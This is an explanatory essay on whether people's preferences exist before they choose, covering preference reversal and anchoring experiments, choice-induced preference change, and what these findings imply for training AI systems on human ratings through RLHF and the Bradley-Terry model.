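# Constructed preferences: do people's wants exist before they choose, and what would delegating choices to AI leave to learn?

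## What it means for a want to exist before a choice

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. A constructed preference is one that the person forms while choosing, pricing, rating or trying the options, partly from cues in the situation. Since the 1970s, psychologists who study decisions have found that people often form preferences this way instead of recalling ones they already had. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) collected this research in *The Construction of Preference*, which also covers the idea in law, marketing, philosophy, environmental policy and economics. The idea matters to anyone who infers what people want from what they choose or say, now including the engineers who train AI systems.

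A woman who has never walked a whole day with a pack is about to buy her first pair of hiking boots. Before she goes to the shop, she wants dry feet, no blisters and a price she can afford. She has no view about ankle height or the stiffness of a sole, because she has never needed one. Forty minutes later, she prefers a leather pair to a lighter fabric pair and can explain why. Which of the two did she want that morning, if either?

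Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler set out three possible answers in 1990 with a joke about baseball umpires, which Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, an article with the same title as the later book, quotes at the start. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. Another calls them as they are. The last umpire's position is that the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Applied to values, the joke gives these views:

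- Values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The buyer preferred leather at breakfast, and the shop took a reading of that preference.
- People know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. She could have told anyone at breakfast that she preferred leather.
- People commonly make their values in the process of elicitation, which means any procedure for finding out what someone prefers. At breakfast there was nothing to report.

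Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the last view best, mainly because equivalent ways of asking kept producing different rankings. The difference between the views matters a lot in practice. Asking the buyer ten times and averaging her answers gets closer to her preference if it already exists, as a temperature does, but if she makes it up in response to the question, there may be no preference for the average to approach.

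### Constructed or discovered

Suppose the buyer finds on her first long walk that she hates stiff soles. She would naturally conclude that she had disliked them all along without knowing it. That is a discovered preference, one that a person already has and learns about through experience. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) gives the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. The child may already be disposed to like sweet food, and this shows as a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tasted both.

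Kivetz and colleagues were responding to the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson accepted that people construct preferences, but argued that much of the evidence for this shows only that they find absolute values hard to judge and rely on whatever comparison is available. He thought people also have stable "inherent" preferences, some of which stay dormant until they come across the right product. Kivetz and colleagues largely agreed, and held that the stable preferences are for broad qualities such as comfort or speed. On their account, the buyer was already disposed toward comfort before entering the shop, and worked out there what comfort implied about leather.

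They also cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson that expresses this kind of mixture:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what option x is worth to the person regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is what x gains or loses from appearing in the set S, and θ is the weight of that context. When θ is zero, the other options make no difference. As θ grows, the person can choose a pair of boots in one shop but not in another shop with different alternatives.

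The formula is hard to apply to a single purchase. Kivetz and colleagues concede that researchers can hardly test whether an inherent preference or a constructed one drove a given choice. A buyer's liking for leather might have come from an unnoticed cue in the shop or from a disposition that nobody had measured. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, calls his notion of inherent preferences unclear and adds that stable preferences are compatible with construction. The second point seems right, since a person can construct a preference once, in a shop, and keep it for thirty years.

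Part of the dispute is about what "constructed" means. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, separate two meanings. The first is that a preference changes with the context. They argue that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judgment and choice. For instance, preferences depend on goals, and goals shift with the situation. The second meaning is that the person calculates the preference while choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this sense, and the useful question is how much, which varies with the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

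Whether a preference changes with context and whether it is calculated at the time of choice are separate questions. A walker who wants wool socks on a cold hill and cotton socks at home has a preference that changes with context, but she may calculate nothing when she chooses, because she has known for years what she wants in each place. Another walker might work out the cost per mile of every pair of boots from scratch and arrive at the same ranking in any shop. Whether a want existed before the choice depends on whether the person had to calculate it, so showing that a preference is sensitive to context does not settle the question.

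### Four tests of a settled preference

Nobody can inspect the buyer's mind at breakfast, so researchers have to work from what she does and says. A settled preference passes four tests:

1. **Does it hold across ways of asking?** If she chooses leather over fabric, she should also offer more money for leather and rate it higher. Slovic describes this as a basic assumption of rational theories of choice: the ranking should depend neither on how someone describes the options nor on how someone elicits the preference. The second half of that assumption is called procedure invariance.
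2. **Does it last?** She should give the same answer next month, unless she has learned something in between.
3. **Does its owner recognise it?** She should be able to state the preference and accept it as hers.
4. **Does it predict new choices?** It should say something about the boots she will pick next year from a different maker.

The third and fourth tests can disagree. Ledgerwood and colleagues (2018) distinguish how strongly sweetness predicts a person's liking for desserts from how much that person says she likes sweetness in general. Someone could sincerely say she has a sweet tooth while her ratings of actual desserts depended on their texture.

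*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human ratings that companies use to train AI systems, uses similar criteria. By these criteria, a genuine preference is stable over time, holds up when the question is reworded, predicts actual choices, and fits the person's related attitudes. The paper traces the concern with stability to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. Many respondents seemed to have no attitude on the question but answered anyway.

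Passing all four tests shows that a preference is settled now, but not when it began. The preference for boots that the buyer built on Saturday may pass every test a year later, while a discovered preference fails the test of recognition until the person discovers it. To show that a want came before a choice, an experimenter has to measure it before the choice, but measuring it may start to build it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make this point in *Constructive Alignment*, where they describe elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form.

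Raters may also understand the same word differently, which none of these consistency checks would catch. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine raters judging whether an answer is "helpful", where one takes the word to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could be perfectly consistent for years, and the average of their ratings would still mix measurements of two different things.

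### How AI systems learn from preferences

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or words. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score, to agree with those comparisons. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They collect comparisons because people can often compare two outputs more easily and reliably than they can score one on its own.

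The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score r<sub>A</sub> and output B the score r<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to a question about hiking boots, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that the first reply will win about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 11 and 10 would also give 73%. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, and that the zero point is a matter of convention.

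Engineers run this calculation backwards, since they have people's clicks and need the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard procedure, which is to adjust the reward model to minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1, a rater who picks the higher-scoring reply adds about 0.31 to the total before averaging, and a rater who picks the other adds about 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap is very close to 1. The reward model then scores replies that no rater has seen, so the method depends on passing the fourth test, the prediction of new choices.

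The formula's main assumption about the person is that a score exists for every possible reply before she compares any of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls it an "oracle reward score". This is the first umpire's view written as algebra, in which the quantity already exists and is read with some error. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes, the formula tolerates noisy and inconsistent answers, especially when two options are close. But it also assumes that one number captures everything a person cares about in a reply, and that rankings never form a cycle. People do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes these cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons.

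Very different groups of raters can produce the same 73–27 split. Every rater might lean mildly toward A. Or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, in which case using a single score also means deciding whose preferences count. Or nobody may have a preference, and most raters click the reply on the left, where A happened to be. The fitted gap is 1 in all three cases. Randomising the positions would move the gap to zero in the last case, but the formula also assigns zero to a person who has weighed both replies carefully and found them equal.

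Engineers can add terms to the formula. For example, *Golden Questions* multiplies the gap by a number representing the rater's commitment, which is 1 in the ideal case and 0 when the rater labels at random. This helps with carelessness but doesn't create a preference where none existed.

### What the field takes for granted

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that defining human values as preferences dominates the theory and practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common this is. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four heavily cited papers, kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment, and had two people code each one. They found that 79% of the 94 papers neither defined nor described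 "values". In 82%, preferences were used to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. They judged that 53% treated values as static.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Coders agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether values were static, little better than chance after the authors corrected for it, so the 53% should carry almost no weight. The authors report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their own table average about 70%. All four starting papers are landmarks of learning from human feedback, and papers that cite them will lean toward preferences, so the review is good evidence about that literature but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

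Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people's ratings of chatbot replies behave like preferences. In PRISM, a public dataset of such ratings, they found 44 cases where one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

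The paper classed 25 of the 44 failures as non-attitudes, where the rater had no preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences. The sorting also relied on content, so an unstable score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude, while one for a contested topic counted as a constructed preference. The finding that content strongly predicts the category is therefore nearly guaranteed by the sorting method. Having no settled view about a greeting such as "Hi there!" also does little harm.

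Their results on wording are more troubling. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. The rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 observations, which passes the first test, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same sabotage. Three pairs are a small sample, and a slip or lapse of attention could explain a single case, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

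The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be any better.

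## Values that depend on how the question is asked

A rater who scores a request at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0 may have made a mistake. Around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an inconsistency that is much harder to explain as a mistake, because they predicted its direction before running the experiment. People would choose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Decision researchers call this preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, which requires choosing and pricing to rank the gambles the same way.

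### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays. This is one of their pairs, with points read as cents:

- **Safe bet:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
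- **Long shot:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives:

Safe bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.89 − $0.03 = $3.86

Long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $4.89 − $1.04 = $3.85

Someone who dislikes risk will prefer the safe bet, and someone who enjoys it may prefer the long shot. Neither taste is a mistake, but a person's choice between the bets and the prices she puts on them should reflect the same taste.

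In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, with imaginary money. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they later asked more for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they went on to reverse it.

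The type of price mattered. When 66 other students named the most they would pay to play each bet, those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot only about half the time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, rose to 27%. People usually ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and sellers asked much more for the long shots. Sellers' prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safe bets.

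In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 students one at a time and paid them their winnings. Each student went through the bets three times, with a reminder of earlier answers before the final round. The pricing procedure rewarded honesty. The student named a selling price, and a roulette wheel then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold at the offer; otherwise the student played the bet. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to you but you ask for $6. If the wheel offers $5, you miss a sale that would have left you a dollar better off. If you ask for $3 and the wheel offers $3.50, you sell for less than the bet is worth to you. Even under these conditions, 56% of safe-bet choices led to a reversal, against 11% of long-shot choices. Collins and James (2015) note that studies of preference reversal usually compare this kind of selling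 price with a plain choice.

Could careless answers produce these numbers? Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and that people give the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The chance of a predicted reversal is then

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

because a person either prefers the safe bet and slips on the price, or prefers the long shot and slips on the choice. The chance of the opposite reversal is

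pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

If people split evenly (p = 1/2), these two expressions are equal, and slips should cause as many reversals in one direction as in the other. But in the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were predicted reversals and 3.1% were opposite ones. Slips can't explain the results with an uneven split either. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p(1 − p), they got more than 0.25 in all three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

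But this rules out only one kind of error, in which people who prefer the safe bet and people who prefer the long shot make mistakes equally often. A sensible price for the safe bet can't go above $4, while a price for the long shot can rise towards $16, so a person with only a vague idea of what either is worth will tend to err in the predicted direction. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, replicated the pattern and timed the choices. Choices associated with reversals took significantly longer, which they explain by a combination of imprecise preferences and overpriced long shots. If they are right, many of these people had an imprecise preference before anyone asked.

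### The same reversals in a casino

Students playing for small sums may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where players staked their own money. A professional dealer ran it for ten weeks, and 44 people, seven of them dealers in the city, completed 53 games. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) and published them in a journal the next year.

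When the bets favoured the player, people chose the safe bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 10% of the time.

The casino game also included bets that favoured the house, made by swapping the wins and losses of the good bets. A player might name a high price for a good bet out of a habit of haggling, or because she wanted to keep the bet and play it. For a bad bet, she names the amount she would pay to get rid of it, and either motive would lead her to offer too little. Players instead offered too much to escape the bets with a small chance of a large loss. In 76% of the cases where they had chosen such a bet over its partner, they later priced it as the worse of the two.

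The evidence from bad bets is weaker than that from good ones, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers. Most of these came from players who priced one bet as attractive and its partner as unattractive, a case the prediction didn't cover. The stakes were also modest for a casino. Chips were worth 5 or 10 cents in 50 of the 53 games, although one player lost $82.75.

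### Do people stand by both answers?

After the third laboratory experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. With those who held out, he described a money pump, a series of trades that each look fine to the person making them but together lose money. Take a student who prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $3.80 but would rather play the safe bet:

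1. The student buys the long shot from the experimenter for $7.
2. She swaps it for the safe bet, which she says she prefers.
3. She sells the safe bet back for $3.80.

The experimenter again owns both bets, the student has lost $3.20 without playing either, and they can repeat the process. After hearing this, three more students changed an answer. Two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected how they felt.

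One student said he looked at the odds when choosing between bets and at the points when pricing them, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". Another said he saw the long shot differently when he had no other bet to compare it with. By the test of recognition, both rankings were the students' own, even though the two contradicted each other.

Researchers still disagree about how people react to seeing such conflicts. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two sets of results on people whose choices between lotteries broke the standard rules of rational choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck found in 2022 that many people endorsed the rules and later revised their choices to fit them, which suggests that the violations were mistakes. Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 and 2025 that people often kept their choices and thought them reasonable in context.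 Critics argue that the 2022 study's design may have made the rules look more compelling than they are.

### Grether and Plott try to explain it away

Economists infer what people want from what they choose and what they pay, so reversals were a serious problem for them. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest human choices. They openly designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics.

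They drew up thirteen objections and possible flaws. Slovic describes how they dealt with the main ones:

- **Motivation.** People may not think hard about imaginary bets, so Grether and Plott used special incentives.
- **Income and order.** Someone who has just won money may take more risks with the next bet, so they controlled for winnings and for the order of the tasks.
- **Indifference.** A person who finds two bets equally good has to pick one anyway, and a different price later would only look like a reversal. Grether and Plott let people say that they were indifferent.
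- **Haggling.** Sellers may ask for more than a thing is worth to them out of habit, so they tested for strategic pricing.
- **The experimenters.** Participants might behave oddly for psychologists, so economists ran the sessions.

Reversals remained common throughout. Real incentives even seemed to make them more frequent, though that comparison depends on how one counts reversals.

In 1982, three other economists, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, raised the payoffs and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. In the same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants and made the possible losses larger. He got somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, and conceded that the effect was real. Reversals did disappear in some experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference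 Reversal Phenomenon* (1993), people who priced bets individually and bidders in an auction gave similar results in the first round but not by the fifth. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman found that watching the bets played out beforehand somewhat reduced the usual reversals but left them more common than the opposite kind.

I put more weight on the first-round answers than some economists have. When a market penalizes inconsistency, people may discover a ranking they already had, or they may just learn to make their answers match. We therefore can't infer from consistent answers at the end of the session whether they had a ranking at the start.

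### Why a price favours the bigger prize

A reversal could arise because people's preferences run in a circle, so that no single ranking fits them, or because pricing and choosing produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. The student who chose the safe bet priced it at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. If her prices are right, she should take the long shot over $5 in cash, and the $5 over the safe bet.

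| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Her prices hold, so her preferences run in a circle |
| Cash | Cash | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| Cash | Safe bet | She did both |

Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, the prices people gave were inconsistent with their choices between a bet and cash. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to match the choice. As Slovic points out, it doesn't mean that the choice was the true preference and the price was wrong.

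The psychological explanation is that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. A person pricing the long shot starts from $16 and adjusts downward for the poor odds, but this means turning a probability into money, and she usually doesn't adjust far enough. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment from $4. When she chooses between the two bets instead, she has no dollar amount to start from, and the odds count for more. A feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, an effect Tversky and colleagues call scale compatibility.

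Several findings support this account:

- In the 1971 experiment with buying prices, the long shot's prize varied from 1.3 to 100 times the safe bet's. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that a larger ratio went with more people pricing the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55 across 49 pairs), but had no relation to which bet people chose (−0.03).
- When the prizes were things like a week of free films or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.
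- Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference.
- The effect doesn't need risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one.

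The 24% that remained with films and dinners suggests that matching units are only part of the cause. Slovic describes another part, the prominence effect, in which people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they set values. In one problem, 67% of people chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People need a reason for a choice, and saving lives is a good one. Filling in a figure forces them to trade lives against money, and they were then much less willing to pay to save more lives.

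Most people surely brought some preferences to these experiments. They wanted more money, better odds and fewer road deaths. But many of them seem to have lacked a fixed rate for trading one of these against another, and they took a rate from the question instead.

### Prices built on a social security number

If people lack a rate of exchange between a good and money, an irrelevant number might be enough to supply it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) with 55 MBA students at their first market research class. They showed the students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, without mentioning the shop prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 25 became $25, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then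 stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could decide a real purchase, because a random device picked which one counted.

The researchers sorted the students into fifths by their digits and averaged the stated prices:

| Social security digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Cordless keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | $16.09 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | $26.82 |
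| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | $29.27 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | $34.55 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | $55.64 |

Students with the highest digits would pay $27.91 for the average wine, more than twice what those with the lowest digits would pay for the rare one. Yet every group valued the rare wine more than the average one, and more than 95% of individual students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. Students knew which item they liked better but had little idea what either was worth in dollars.

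The threefold gap makes the effect look more consistent than it was. Each fifth held only about 11 students, and much of the wine gap comes from a jump in the highest fifth. The effect was significant for all six products, but the correlation between digits and price for the average wine was 0.33, so the digits accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in price between students.

### How an arbitrary start produces orderly answers

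Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, the price of $25 falls within both ranges, so she could say yes or no to either wine. If she says yes to the average wine, she then has to value the rare one at more than $25, because it is the better wine. Her later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that was close to arbitrary.

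Students might not know what wine costs, so the researchers next tested something with no market price. They played an unpleasant high-pitched tone through headphones, asked people whether they would hear it again for a given sum, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths. Everyone had just heard the tone, so they knew what it was like. People whose first question mentioned 50 cents later asked for about 60 cents on average, while those whose first question mentioned 10 cents asked for 40 cents. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds.

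Another experiment used tones ten times as long, with payments to match, and varied the order in which people priced them. In either order, people asked for more money for longer tones. But those who priced the 100-second tone first asked for $3.78 to hear it, while those who priced it last, after two longer tones, asked for $2.01.

The most direct evidence that a value formed during the session comes from an experiment with 44 students and three different sounds. Half of them considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same payments in reverse. For the first sound, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the third sound, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90 cents, so the students had apparently formed a price during the experiment. But with only about 22 students in each group, the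 experiment may have been too small to detect a difference for the first sound.

This is how orderly data can hide an arbitrary starting point. Ariely and colleagues found that the ratios between a person's prices for different durations were much the same whatever the first question had mentioned. Roughly, then,

price = a × g(duration)

where g rises with duration in a similar way for everyone, and a is a personal multiplier that the first question can shift. An economist who sees one person's prices can work out g and will find her perfectly sensible. Nothing in those prices shows whether a came from how much she hates the noise or from a number someone mentioned beforehand. It takes a second group with a different starting number to reveal that.

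Even people who choose at random can produce a normal-looking demand curve, as the economist Gary Becker observed in 1962. Someone with $60 who buys a random number of $10 bottles of wine, from zero to six, buys three on average. At $20 a bottle she can afford at most three and buys one and a half on average, so her demand falls as the price rises even though she has no preferences about wine.

Trading doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the starting number. When Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid against each other for payment to hear the tone, bidders within each group came closer to agreeing on what it was worth, but they converged towards the level their group had started from. The average payment per tone was 59 cents in groups that began with a high number and 8 cents in groups that began with a low one.

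However, people with high and low starting numbers ranked the tone about the same against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The numbers also did not significantly affect whether people preferred the tone to having a finger squeezed in a vise. So people may well have already disliked the noise, but the experiments show that they mostly did not have a dollar price for it beforehand.

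### How well the anchoring result holds up

Psychologists call the effect of an irrelevant starting number anchoring. Later attempts to repeat these experiments found weaker anchoring. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used a similar procedure and found very weak effects with common market goods and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with unpleasant tones and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

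Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a striking first result deserves caution. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, that experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time, and that they report a false one 5% of the time. The chance that a positive result is true is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

A second independent success would raise the probability from 64% to about 97%, while a failure would lower it substantially. Anchoring had support from other experiments before 2003, so its starting odds were better than one in ten. A result that misses significance doesn't show that an effect is zero. It is fair to conclude that irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay, but they are unlikely to triple the price someone will pay for a bottle of wine. The evidence for preference reversal is stronger, since sceptics kept finding it in experiments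 they had designed to remove it.

### When the context tells people something

Even if both effects are real, people who construct their preferences aren't necessarily irrational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that researchers often confuse constructing preferences with being irrational. Nobody needs a ready-made value for every possible object, and a person can work one out on the spot in a reasonable way. The wording of a question or the set of options on offer often carries useful information, but the usual tests of consistency assume that it doesn't.

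People respond more favorably to a treatment when doctors say it has a 90% survival rate than when they say it has a 10% mortality rate. The figures are equivalent, but speakers are more likely to mention survival when a new treatment saves more people than the old one did, and listeners who hear the survival rate infer that it does. In a 2017 experiment, Leong and colleagues found that the wording had less effect when they blocked such inferences.

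More people become organ donors in countries where donation is the default and they have to opt out than in countries where they have to opt in. McKenzie and colleagues report that people who imagined setting the policy tended to make donation the default if they favoured it themselves. They also report that people who learned that donation was the default inferred that the policymakers favoured it. A default therefore acts as a recommendation, and someone who has never thought about donation may reasonably give that recommendation some weight.

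McKenzie and colleagues propose judging consistency by whether a preference changes as much as the person's beliefs justify, rather than by whether it stays the same in every context. Suppose an opt-out policy persuades someone that experts favour donation, and that belief makes her more willing to donate. She may then be consistent in agreeing to donate under that policy and declining under another.

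This defence works well for wording and defaults, but it doesn't cover the experiments with social security numbers. A student knows that her own number has nothing to do with wine or noise. If people had treated the starting numbers as information, the order should not have mattered either, yet among the 44 students who heard three sounds, the first number affected the final price more than the most recent one did. Preference reversals between bets are also hard to defend this way, because people were given the exact odds and payoffs of both bets, and being asked for a price told them nothing new. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered a different excuse, that rough methods save effort and usually give results close to the best available. Outside a laboratory, few people meet anyone trying to run a money pump on them.

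Whether an influence is reasonable matters to anyone who asks people what they want. Averaging answers across different contexts makes sense if the context only adds noise, but it loses useful information if people were learning from the context. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1993 that people who run surveys on environmental policy should accept that they help to build the values they measure, and so should build them openly by taking respondents through each consideration in turn. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a harder problem in medicine. On this view, a doctor who explains the options so that the patient can decide is also helping to form the patient's preference, and MacLean had no simple rule for doing that without taking over the decision.

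## Does choosing something make people like it more?

The buyer of hiking boots left the shop preferring leather to fabric. She may have chosen leather because she already preferred it, or choosing it may be part of the reason she prefers it now. Psychologists call the second possibility choice-induced preference change, which means liking an option more because you chose it or less because you rejected it. If choosing changes preferences, economists who measure preferences by asking people to choose may change them in the process.

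### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the standard experiment in 1956. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe its three steps:

1. A person rates a set of items, such as posters or music albums, by how much she likes them.
2. The experimenter picks two items that she rated about the same and asks her to choose one.
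3. She rates the whole set again.

Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers add the rise and the fall and call the total the spread. If the chosen poster rises from 5 to 5.6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4.9, the spread is 0.7.

Psychologists have mainly explained the spread in two ways. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a hard choice is uncomfortable because the chosen poster has faults and the rejected one has merits, and people ease the discomfort by adjusting how much they like each. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their own tastes from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, concludes that she must like it and buys it again,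 having forgotten that she was in a rush that day or that the shampoo was on special offer.

### A gap that appears although nothing changed

In 2010, more than fifty years after Brehm, Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that his experiment would produce a spread even among people whose preferences never changed.

Suppose a person rates two posters 5 each, but truly values them at 5.4 and 4.6, because ratings are a bit noisy. Asked to choose, she picks the poster she values at 5.4. She has no reason to make the same errors again, so her second ratings will be 5.4 and 4.6 on average. The chosen poster's rating has then risen by 0.4 and the rejected one's has fallen by 0.4, a spread of 0.8, even though she values both posters exactly as she did at the start.

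The false spread shrinks if she sometimes picks the poster she likes less. If she picks the one she likes more 80% of the time, the average spread is (0.8 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48. It disappears only if her choice is unrelated to what she likes. Chen and Risen prove the general result from three assumptions that seem hard to reject: ratings are right on average, ratings contain some error, and choices depend at least partly on preferences.

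The false spread is larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a difference that researchers had often taken as a sign of dissonance. If someone rates two posters 8 and 3, you learn almost nothing new from her choice between them. Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times with ten imaginary people whose preferences could not change. Hard choices produced a spread, and easy ones produced almost none. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling. When both were unattractive, most of it came from the chosen item's rating rising. Dissonance theory predicts all of these patterns, so finding them in real people can't confirm the theory.

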